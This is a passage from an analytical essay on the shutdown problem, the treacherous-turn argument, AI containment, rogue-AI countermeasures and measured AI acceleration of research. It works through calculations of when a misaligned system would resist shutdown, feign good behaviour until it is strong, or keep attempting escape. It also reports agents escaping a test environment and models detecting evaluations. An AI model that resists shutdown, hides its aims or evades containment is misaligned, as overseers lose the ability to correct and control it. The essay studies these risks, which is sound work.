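Thorstad thinks such agents would perform much worse than ordinary ones. If a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100, an ordinary agent takes the long run and gets 100 coins. A neutral agent takes each run half the time and averages 50.5 coins, yet its usefulness score is still perfect. A company whose agent abandons half its long projects would be tempted to remove the safeguard. The size of the loss in practice depends on how often an agent can change the length of its own run, and developers could presumably set that length themselves for many jobs.

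### An agent that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) approaches the problem by making the agent uncertain. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to a human, $U$, which may be positive or negative. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

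Suppose that the robot cares only about the human's interests, and that the human knows $U$ and decides sensibly. The human will allow the action if $U$ is positive and stop it otherwise, so waiting is worth

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\geq\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without asking. If the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10, acting at once is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 6 on average, because the human blocks the action when it would be harmful. The robot keeps the off switch working because the human knows something it doesn't.

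The robot has less reason to wait if the human makes mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, waiting is worth $6 - 10e$, which is better than acting only if $e$ is below 0.4. In general, when a good and a bad result matter equally and the robot thinks the action is probably good, it should wait only if the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong. A robot that is 95 per cent sure of its plan should wait only if the human errs less than 5 per cent of the time. As it learns more about people and grows more confident, it has less reason to consult them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. It also calls the distributions in the original paper typically unrealistic.

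A very confident robot might not need an off switch if its confidence is justified and it wants what people want, but its confidence is a problem when it is wrong. The off-switch game also assumes that the robot's payoff is the human's payoff. A robot with a different goal could be unsure what the human wants, but the answer would be irrelevant to that goal. So the game describes a sound way to design an agent, but it doesn't show that an agent with the wrong goal would accept shutdown.

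*Human Control* (2023) later made the requirement more exact, defining a shutdown problem as solved if the agent's expected benefit to the human is at least zero. The model separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, which counts as complete only when any subagents have also stopped. This distinction matters in the feared scenario because a system could obey an order to stop after it had already started a copy of itself elsewhere.

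### Drives from evolution

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun reject premise 3. They think animals have their drives because of evolution, and that the ability to solve problems doesn't give a system such drives. Turner and colleagues cite a 2019 article by LeCun and Anthony Zador and a 2020 conversation between Pinker and Stuart Russell for the view that the worry comes from treating machines like people.

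This objection would probably defeat premise 3 if the premise meant that a machine would fear death, but the argument from goals assumes neither fear nor evolution. The claims agent avoids both shutdown and the loss of its database password because either would stop it from settling claims. Turner's theorem also assumes nothing about psychology.

The objection still has some force, because plenty of capable programs do nothing to stay on. A chess program searches for the best move, and no move affects whether the program keeps running. The argument from goals applies only to a system that has aims, represents itself as part of the world, and can work out how shutdown would affect those aims. Gallow asks why a machine couldn't compose emails, manage someone's money and direct air traffic without wanting anything, though he sets the question aside. Companies that sell agents for long projects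 have a motive to build systems that keep pursuing an aim through interruptions. That makes future systems less likely to resemble the chess program, but their aims may not be stable enough to make them protect themselves.

### Whether rationality favours survival

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, which he names Sia, will have desires drawn at random from all possible desires. He then asks what rationality alone would lead Sia to do. If Sia has only two possible actions, and no further choices follow, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other, even if one of them is to accept shutdown.

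A bias appears once there are later choices. In one of his games, Sia sees a new prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are five prizes and Sia's liking for each is an independent random draw, the first is its favourite only one time in five, so it waits four times in five. This is the same $n/(n+1)$ as in the small example, with $n = 4$.

But Gallow concludes that a bias towards having more choices isn't a bias towards staying alive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives a round, it faces the same decision again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many involve playing at least one round, so with random desires Sia will probably play.

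He finds better support for goal preservation. Say that Sia can choose between $a$ and $b$ with its present desires, or adopt new desires that will make it choose $a$. The three possible results are that it keeps its desires and gets $a$, keeps them and gets $b$, or changes them and gets $a$. If Sia's liking for each result is drawn independently from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best two times in three. He also finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance. He thinks none of the three biases makes catastrophe the default outcome, since a bias can make an action more likely without making it likely. Thorstad also names another philosopher, Nate Sharadin, among the thesis's critics.

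Gallow's results undermine the claim that rationality alone makes agents want to survive. They have less force against premise 3, because developers don't choose goals at random. Most random desires would make no sense to a person and would be useless to a company. Useful goals tend to involve finishing something, and an agent usually has to be running to finish it. Gallow mentions an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. He is right that it has no use for advanced technology or a hoard of resources, but it still has a reason to avoid being switched off before it delivers the milk. A research system with a ten-year project could have the same kind of reason for ten years.

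His findings also suggest that people monitoring AI systems for dangerous behavior should watch responses to retraining at least as closely as responses to shutdown. An agent that acts to preserve its goals might resist shutdown only because it predicts that it will restart with different ones.

### Trained systems aren't random draws

Critics have a more direct reason to reject the theorems, which is that developers train an AI towards some goals and away from others. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a person who robs old ladies, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more criminal rearrangements without making him any more likely to be a criminal. Similarly, if a trained AI is reasonably, though imperfectly, able to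 learn values, counting rearrangements is weak evidence of which goals it will have.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried in 2023 to extend the theorem to trained agents. They assume that training makes an agent behave well in the situations it has met, and that every reward function consistent with this behaviour is equally likely. The agent then meets an unfamiliar situation in which it can shut down or move to other unfamiliar states, including one it can keep returning to. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping the rewards for shutdown and for the state it can return to produces a function that favours staying on, provided the agent is patient enough. Training can't have ruled out one of these functions without ruling out the other, because the agent met neither state during training. As the number of states it can return to grows, the probability that it accepts shutdown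 approaches zero.

Thorstad replies that agents can apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases. An agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes won't be undecided about stealing an albino snake just because it has never seen one. Modern systems learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, so a system that has learned to honour requests to stop could also honour them in new situations.

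This shows that not all consistent goals are equally likely, but generalisation can also go wrong. In an experiment Thorstad describes, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. In new surroundings with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored chests. Developers rewarded another agent for seeing few dry tomato plants, and it put a bucket over its head. Thorstad answers that these were very simple systems, and that a language model can explain why collecting useless keys is a mistake. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

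A good answer in a conversation is some evidence that a model understands ordinary morality, but weaker evidence about what it would do in the middle of a long task, where training may have rewarded it for getting past obstacles. An agent can know what its operators want and still act on something else, as people do. So the critics have shown that nobody can derive the probability of resistance from a theorem, but not that the probability is low. Experiments on shutdown are a better way to find out whether it is.

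### From a reason to an act

Even if a trained system has a reason to resist, it would weigh that reason against everything else it values. Thorstad would find a great deal of money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He asks defenders of the argument to show that an AI would care so little about such things that it would disempower humanity to get its way. He adds in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the important cases are those in which a human has asked an agent to stop because its actions would lead to catastrophe. A system that ignores a shutdown notice to finish some arithmetic might still stop when asked for that reason.

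Premise 3 requires only that the system resist strongly and steadily enough to matter once it has become far more capable, not that it aim at catastrophe. But Thorstad's point about competing values does apply, and a small calculation shows how it interacts with growing capability. Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 10 and staying within its orders at 3, and shutdown would leave the task unfinished. If resistance would succeed with probability $q$, resisting is worth $10q - 3$ more than complying.

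| Chance that resistance succeeds | Gain from resisting |
|---|---|
| 5% | −2.5 |
| 30% | 0 |
| 90% | 6 |

When its chance of success, $q$, is 5 per cent, the agent complies, and its operators might reasonably conclude that it respects their authority. At 90 per cent it resists, although its values haven't changed. Gallow warns against assuming that costs fall as intelligence rises, because a cost is something an agent doesn't want, and nobody knows what a superintelligence wouldn't want. His warning applies to the cost of 3 in this example but not to $q$, which depends on skill.

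The table would look different if the agent could not trade away obedience. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a human. One requirement is that once the human tells the AI to shut down, blocking the shutdown must always be worse than some other option. The non-Archimedean utilities in the title are values that no amount of another good can outweigh. An agent that ranked obedience this way would comply at 90 per cent as readily as at 5. Such an agent is mathematically possible, but Thornley argues that it would be difficult to train an aversion to interfering with the button, and developers would need the aversion to hold in situations the system never met in training.

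## Why such a system would be hard to contain, and what critics answer

If training can't guarantee that a system will accept shutdown, its operators need another way to limit the harm it can do. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom separates methods that shape a system's goals from methods that limit what it can do, and premise 5 is about the limits. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) lists four kinds from his book. Operators can cut the system's connections to the outside world, make it depend on rewards that people control, give it poor hardware or data, or set tripwires that shut it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous. According to premise 5, none of these would hold against a system that had improved itself far beyond its operators.

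### Isolation and usefulness

*The leakproof singularity* (2009) reports a talk in which the philosopher David Chalmers described an extreme form of boxing. Developers would create their AI inside a simulated world, give it no outside input and no hint that its world was a simulation, and go slowly. They could watch the simulated minds, but the minds must not see how people reacted. Otherwise a superintelligence could learn from those reactions how to persuade someone to release it.

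Chalmers concedes in *The Singularity* that a perfectly leakproof AI would be pointless, because an AI has to affect people somehow to be useful, and even watching it lets information out.

A milder proposal is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in 2012 that an oracle might be safer than an AI that is free to act, but could still be dangerous. Bostrom's book also examines oracles. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the book, reports Bostrom's finding that most of the intuitively appealing safety measures would be surprisingly dangerous.

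An oracle's benefits and dangers both come through its answers. If it answers one yes-or-no question a day, its users get 365 bits of information a year, about as much as 45 characters of text. That leaves little room for manipulation, but it's also far too little to describe a new drug. An oracle that writes a hundred pages of instructions could be very useful, but a user who could tell that every line was harmless would have had little need for the oracle.

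Containment is harder in the feared scenario because the system does AI research. It produces code and training data that the company uses to build the next system, so the operators could cut every network connection and still carry its work out of containment themselves.

### Tests on yesterday's system

Operators can test their safeguards only against a system they already have. If that system never gets past the safeguards in 1,000 tests, and the tests resemble real use, the operators can be 95 per cent confident that it would get past them less than 0.3 per cent of the time. But they can infer little from that result about a successor whose abilities have jumped.

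Bostrom argues that even the present system's good behaviour may be poor evidence of good aims. If a system with bad aims foresees that people will shut it down or retrain it for misbehaving, it has a reason to behave well while it is weak and to stop once it could resist successfully. He calls this a treacherous turn.

A simple comparison shows when such a system would wait. Let $q_1$ be the chance that resistance succeeds now, $q_2$ the chance that it succeeds later, and $d$ the chance that people retrain or replace the system in the meantime. If the system regards a failed attempt and a retraining as equally bad, waiting is better when

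$$(1-d)\,q_2 > q_1.$$

If resistance has a 5 per cent chance of success now and a 90 per cent chance after a jump in capability, the system has a better chance of succeeding by waiting, unless people are more than 94 per cent likely to retrain or replace it first.

Without a jump, the system has less reason to wait. Suppose its chance of success would rise only from 5 to 6 per cent before the next retraining, and people are 50 per cent likely to bring the retraining forward. Waiting then gives it a 3 per cent chance of success, compared with 5 per cent if it tries at once, so it does better to try at once, when it will probably fail and give itself away. It also does better to try at once if the jump would produce a successor with different aims, because the old system would gain nothing from the jump. A treacherous turn is therefore a bigger worry in the single-discovery scenario than in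 a gradual takeoff, provided the system expects the discovery.

The argument also requires a weak system to have a stable aim, understand its own situation and keep up the pretence everywhere, which is a lot to expect. If the system performs ten million tasks before the jump and gives itself away in one task per million, it will make ten slips on average, and the chance that it makes none is about 1 in 22,000. Critics can reasonably expect a system's early attempts at deception to be clumsy.

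But a slip only helps if somebody notices it and understands what it means. If developers train the slip away, they may remove the aim behind it, or they may only teach the system to hide that aim better. Deception may also be getting easier. AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which summarizes an assessment by an international group of experts, notes that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and that some find loopholes in their evaluations.

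### Copies and rivals

A company that runs a million copies of a system gives each of them a chance to escape. If every copy has a one-in-a-million chance on any given day, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them escapes that day is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

Real copies wouldn't be independent, since they would all have had the same training. If one copy can find a weakness in the safeguards, thousands of others probably can too. On the other hand, operators who catch one copy trying to escape have learned something about all of them.

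Competition makes strict containment hard to sustain. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and containment slows its research by a fifth. It loses a fifth of a month of its lead every month, so the lead disappears after 15 months. Its managers may decide to relax the rules before then, especially if they think the rival is less careful. Bostrom recommends that AI projects collaborate, but Brundage complains that the book doesn't explain how to get companies in a competitive market to do so.

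### The undecidability proof

In a 2021 journal article, Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it is harmless, so operators cannot rely on such a check to screen every program before running it. The proof starts from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop on a given input.

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. If such a method existed, someone could use it to write a contrary program that reads the text of another program and checks whether that program stops when it receives its own text as input. If the other program stops, the contrary program runs forever, and if it doesn't, the contrary program stops. When given its own text, the contrary program would then stop exactly when it doesn't stop, which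 is impossible.

The proof about harm turns a harm checker into a solution to the halting problem. Let $\text{Harm}(R,D)$ be a procedure that correctly reports, for any program $R$ and input $D$, whether running $R$ on $D$ will harm people. Take any program $T$ with input $I$, and write a new program, HaltHarm, that does the following:

1. Run $T$ on $I$.
2. If that run ever ends, do something that harms people.

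Alfonseca and colleagues assume that step 1 is harmless in itself, so HaltHarm does harm if and only if $T$ stops:

$$\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm},(T,I)) = \text{true} \iff T \text{ halts on } I.$$

Anyone with a perfect harm checker could therefore solve the halting problem. Since nobody can solve it, there is no perfect harm checker.

The same method works for any property of what a program computes, except properties that all programs have or that none has. This result is known as Rice's theorem, and *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out the proof. The proof takes a program $q$ that has the property and builds a machine that first runs $T$ on $I$ and then, if that run ends, behaves like $q$. If $T$ never stops, the machine produces no output. If a program without output lacks the property, a test for the property would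 therefore again reveal whether $T$ stops. (If such a program has the property, the proof uses a $q$ that lacks it.) Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people may not even know when superintelligence has arrived, because no general test can identify it.

The proof is sound, but it establishes less than the paper's title suggests. The theorem doesn't depend on intelligence, so it applies equally to word processors and phone apps. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use their phones every day without proof that an app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but accept that computability theory can't settle the question.

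The theorem also leaves open whether people can answer the question for a particular program. For example, a program that prints one line and stops is plainly harmless. The paper's example of a hard problem is finding the "busy beaver", the program that writes the most symbols before stopping among all programs of a given size on a very simple computer. No general procedure can do this, and when the paper first appeared, nobody had managed to analyse about 40 programs of one small size. An online collaboration settled all the remaining cases in 2024.

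Developers could also build only systems that they know how to check. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, but argue that developers could assemble provably aligned systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. They would also require every system to stop after a finite number of steps. Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that such proofs work only for very restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains, and that a superintelligence useful against epidemics or poverty could not work under those restrictions. They may be right, but this is a judgement about engineering and doesn't follow from the theorem. For today's models, the more basic practical obstacle is that nobody has a mathematical definition of harm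 to people that a proof could use.

Under the paper's definition, a machine is containable only if operators can stop it whenever it would do harm and let it run whenever it wouldn't. But operators who are willing to stop some harmless programs don't need a perfect checker, because they can refuse to run anything they can't show to be safe. This makes the system somewhat less useful, as boxing does.

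The proof itself relies on containment, since step 1 of HaltHarm is harmless only because Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the program $T$ has no access to the outside world while it runs. Their theorem limits how well people can predict harm, but a physical barrier, if it works, doesn't depend on prediction. So the proof supports premise 5 mainly by ruling out a universal inspector that could vet every successor before it ran.

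### Chips, power and money

In a response to Chalmers on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci wrote that the easiest answer was to unplug the machines running the virtual world. This is a strong objection while a system runs only on its developer's computers, but it assumes that the operators know they have a reason to unplug it and are willing to do so. A successful treacherous turn would keep them from knowing, and a company that earned most of its income from the system might hesitate to shut it down.

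Even an escaped system would need processors, electricity and a way to pay for them. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) points out that the system might have to gather computing power from scattered devices while facing defences, whereas its pursuers could use whole data centres. If the system controlled 1,000 processors and its developer had a million, the developer could run a thousand times as many copies of the same software.

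Better software weakens this check. After ten doublings in efficiency, the 1,000 processors could do what a million did before. A developer with the same improvements would still be ahead, but the escaped system might no longer need anything scarce. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like system of human ability could run on one consumer graphics card, such a system could hide among the millions of cards people already own.

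Defenders would also have AI. Chan and colleagues, in their paper on automated AI research, think that cyber attacks and defences could both operate at AI speed and keep pace with each other. They are less confident about using AI to oversee AI, which they call an unsolved challenge. A defending system that is a copy of the escaped one may share its aims, so defenders would need systems they had good reason to trust.

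Critics add that a system that is not superhuman would make detectable mistakes, and that one failed attempt would expose it. The 2026 breaches, in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into another company's computers, support this argument only in part. People discovered the breaches, but only after agents that were not superhuman had escaped containment.

### If a system did get out

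Vermeer considers the worst case, in which an AI has spread around the world and threatens imminent catastrophe. He asks what the United States could do quickly, on its own and with worldwide effect, and examines three options.

One way to attack such an AI would be to set off nuclear explosions high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. A single explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them. Buildings would shield much of the equipment inside, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack. People would also lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight the AI.

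Another option is to shut down the Internet. Its operators built it to keep working when parts fail, and many organisations in many countries control those parts. It has more than 1,500 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only slow the AI's spread and hinder its coordination. People would still have to find and remove it, and organise the search without the Internet.

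The remaining option is to release specialised AI programs that compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt it down and delete it. Vermeer thinks these are more likely to work, but calls them highly speculative. A program hunting the rogue AI might itself escape human control if it had enough freedom to win, but strict limits might cause it to lose. He suggests that access to data centres might compensate for those limits.

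He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, so prevention is essential, and that countries should coordinate their plans before a crisis. His study deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre. The study is good evidence that recovery would be very hard once an AI had spread, but it doesn't address how hard it would be to stop the AI before it spread beyond the data centre.

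A different RAND group found gaps at that earlier stage. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) reports that governments and companies have no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It warns that containment may not work if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk. Much of what it recommends is ordinary preparation, such as agreeing on definitions, deciding who must report what to whom, and holding regular exercises. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes one such exercise, in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They needed to know who or what was behind the attack before settling on an international response, and finding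 out could use up much of the time available.

Vermeer is more hopeful about safeguards that engineers build in advance. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue that even a superintelligence would have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. One of their examples is the one-time pad, a method of encryption that combines a message with a random key of the same length. If the key is truly random, secret and never reused, then for any message $m$ and encrypted text $c$,

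$$P(m \mid c) = P(m).$$

An eavesdropper can learn nothing about the message from the encrypted text except its length. Eight encrypted letters could stand for any of about 209 billion possible messages, with no evidence favouring one over another. A more intelligent eavesdropper would do no better, because the encrypted text doesn't contain the information needed to choose among them.

An AI could still steal the key or persuade somebody to hand it over. Vermeer and Heitzenrater would therefore require several people to approve important actions. If an AI had an independent 10 per cent chance of persuading each of three people, it would persuade all three only once in a thousand attempts, and anyone who refused could raise the alarm. The chances would be much less independent if one argument worked on everybody. Vermeer and Heitzenrater claim only that each defence slows the attacker and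 makes detection more likely.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that success would be valuable because defences that stopped a superintelligence from doing harm would also stop a criminal or a government using one, which containment inside a laboratory would not. But it also argues that RAND is too optimistic. The criticism seems fair, because a one-time pad protects messages between people who already share a secret key, and protecting every hospital, power station and bank is a far larger job.

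### Before the jump and after it

The critics' best arguments apply to systems that have not yet become nearly general. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*, the international experts think loss of control could occur if systems learn to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown, but they disagree widely about how likely this is. AI Governance Tracker reports that they judge current systems to lack the capabilities for a full loss of control, though the systems are improving in the relevant areas. They made that judgement before the breaches of summer 2026, which were serious but fell well short of a full loss of control.

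Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a plan for responding to such incidents. He takes his definition from the same report and separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. The critics have a good case that people could regain control before the jump, even if at great cost, but a weaker case that no system would get out.

How much protection one failed attempt gives depends on how often failure leads to detection. Suppose each escape attempt succeeds with probability $s$, fails and alerts the operators with probability $f$, and otherwise fails unnoticed. If the system keeps trying until it either escapes or alerts the operators, who then stop it for good, its chance of escaping is

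$$\frac{s}{s+f}.$$

| System | Success per attempt | Detected failure per attempt | Chance of eventual escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 1% | 20% | 5% |
| Improved | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| After a jump | 10% | 1% | 91% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how both sides can be right about different systems. A clumsy system is detected long before it succeeds, needs scarce hardware, and faces defenders whose AI is at least as good. After a jump in capability, it might have none of these weaknesses. Operators could then learn little from their old tests, and the system's past good behaviour would be weak evidence of safety if it had been waiting for an opportunity.

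Some considerations apply at both stages. People will always want useful output from the system, and rivals will always put pressure on a careful company. The undecidability theorem applies to weak and strong systems alike, so it can't explain why the jump would matter. Unbreakable encryption and the need for electricity would also limit a superintelligence, but only where people have built their defences around them.

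The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that control would be lost gradually. The world would then spend some time in the middle row of the table, where escapes become more likely but people still have a reasonable chance of catching most attempts. A sudden jump would skip that stage. Operators would have to rely on existing barriers that work without outwitting the system, such as a power supply that someone can cut by hand, and use them before the system was running anywhere else.

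## How strong is the feedback loop now, and would a crossing be noticed?

Operators can prepare for a jump only if somebody can tell how close it is. If the approach is gradual, that means measuring how close the feedback loop is to self-sustaining acceleration, the point at which progress would speed up even if companies added no staff or computing power.

### A threshold of 15 per cent

Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. The index combines a model's scores on many tests into one measure of capability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching its researchers from the older model to the newer one made their research 15 per cent more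 productive.

The threshold comes from a product of three quantities:

$$r \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1$$

Here $r$ is the returns to research effort, and $\varepsilon$ is the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point. The 6.5 is how many ECI points a developer gains when software becomes about 2.7 times as efficient to train. Cunningham and colleagues set $r$ at 1 because training efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled every year, so $\varepsilon$ has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. At exactly that value, a one-point gain raises research effort by 15 per cent, which in time makes the software 15 per cent more efficient and so adds one more point.

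They estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is $\ln 4/16$, or just under 9 per cent a point. One point would then lead to a further 0.56 of a point, so the loop would have a little over half the strength it needs.

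The fourfold figure is a guess by the people who use the model, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what it would mean if taken literally: Anthropic would be equally happy with no AI at all and technical staff who did four hours' work in every hour, meetings included. Redwood thinks that very unlikely. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. The conclusion changes a lot with the figure:

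| Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Further points that one point leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 |
| 12 times | 16% | 1.01 |

The top two rows are close to Naam's estimate that the loop has between a tenth and a fifth of the strength it needs. Even the fourfold gain gives 0.19, within that range, if it applies only to researchers' labour and if labour makes up a third of research effort, as one estimate of spending suggests. So most of the gap between Naam's estimate and that of Cunningham and colleagues could come from how much each trusts what engineers say about themselves.

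The 15 per cent threshold is no more certain than the 9 per cent figure. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that training efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would put $r$ at about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7 per cent, which the 9 per cent figure already exceeds. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort were growing tenfold a year and efficiency only threefold, the threshold would be 32 per cent.

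An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the first eight points did nothing for research and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight was worth 17 per cent, and the crossing has already happened. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite Anthropic's comparison of Claude with human researchers on research decisions. The Mythos Preview model did better than the humans 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025.

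### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The estimate that Anthropic now makes two years' progress in one comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR placed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on headcount, training compute and the test scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work.

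METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The confidence interval doesn't capture all of the uncertainty. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this lower estimate may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' are. If the earlier figures were understated, part of the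 apparent acceleration is an error in the baseline.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but that is a guess about the present, and other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. On those figures, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without the extra help from AI, instead of 1.9 times.

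Nearly all of this is AI helping human researchers. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's caution that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. So recursive self-improvement in the strict sense has not begun at Anthropic.

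The 1.9-fold pace also gives a rough reading of the loop's strength. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, a loop of constant strength $s$ eventually multiplies the pace of progress by

$$\frac{1}{1-s},$$

as long as staff and computing power keep growing steadily. If the loop's strength rose from 0.1 to 0.53, the pace would rise 1.9-fold and the loop would still fade out once the inputs stopped growing. METR's finding therefore fits an estimate of 0.56 quite comfortably. It is harder to square with Naam's 0.1 to 0.2, because a loop that weak speeds progress up by a quarter at most. Anyone who wants to keep his figure has to say that METR's baseline is wrong or that AI deserves much less than 80 per cent of the credit, and METR's own caveats leave room for both.

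### Twelvefold, twofold and 26 per cent

Other figures from Anthropic appear to contradict this one, but they come from informal polls on Slack. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At face value, that doubling alone would clear the 15 per cent threshold, unless the new model were more than four and a half points ahead of Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's.

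Counting output has the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Controlled experiments would be better than either, but they have become harder to run. METR (2026) reported in February that the developers and tasks missing from its study of AI and productivity may be the ones AI helps most.

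Anthropic also keeps an index of who leads its research. The company says that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Humans still supervised the work Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Even if that 26 per cent took no time and the rest went at its old speed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. If research has sped up more than that, most of the gain must come from Claude's help with the work that people lead, which is what the staff told METR.

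Anthropic's August Risk Report, as summarised by Benzinga (2026), said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The system card, or safety document, published with Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at a factor of 1.5 or more, and the one for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR's 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, the last of which finished training in September or October. All of these figures are below 2 and within METR's interval.

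So the statements can all be true, but the August wording made the company sound surer than it was. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report had a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that Anthropic did "exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to a dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the threshold has now been crossed. Nobody can measure the pace to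 within even 20 per cent, so a rule that depends on whether the figure is above 2 leaves the company to decide whether the threshold has been crossed.

### What researchers expected

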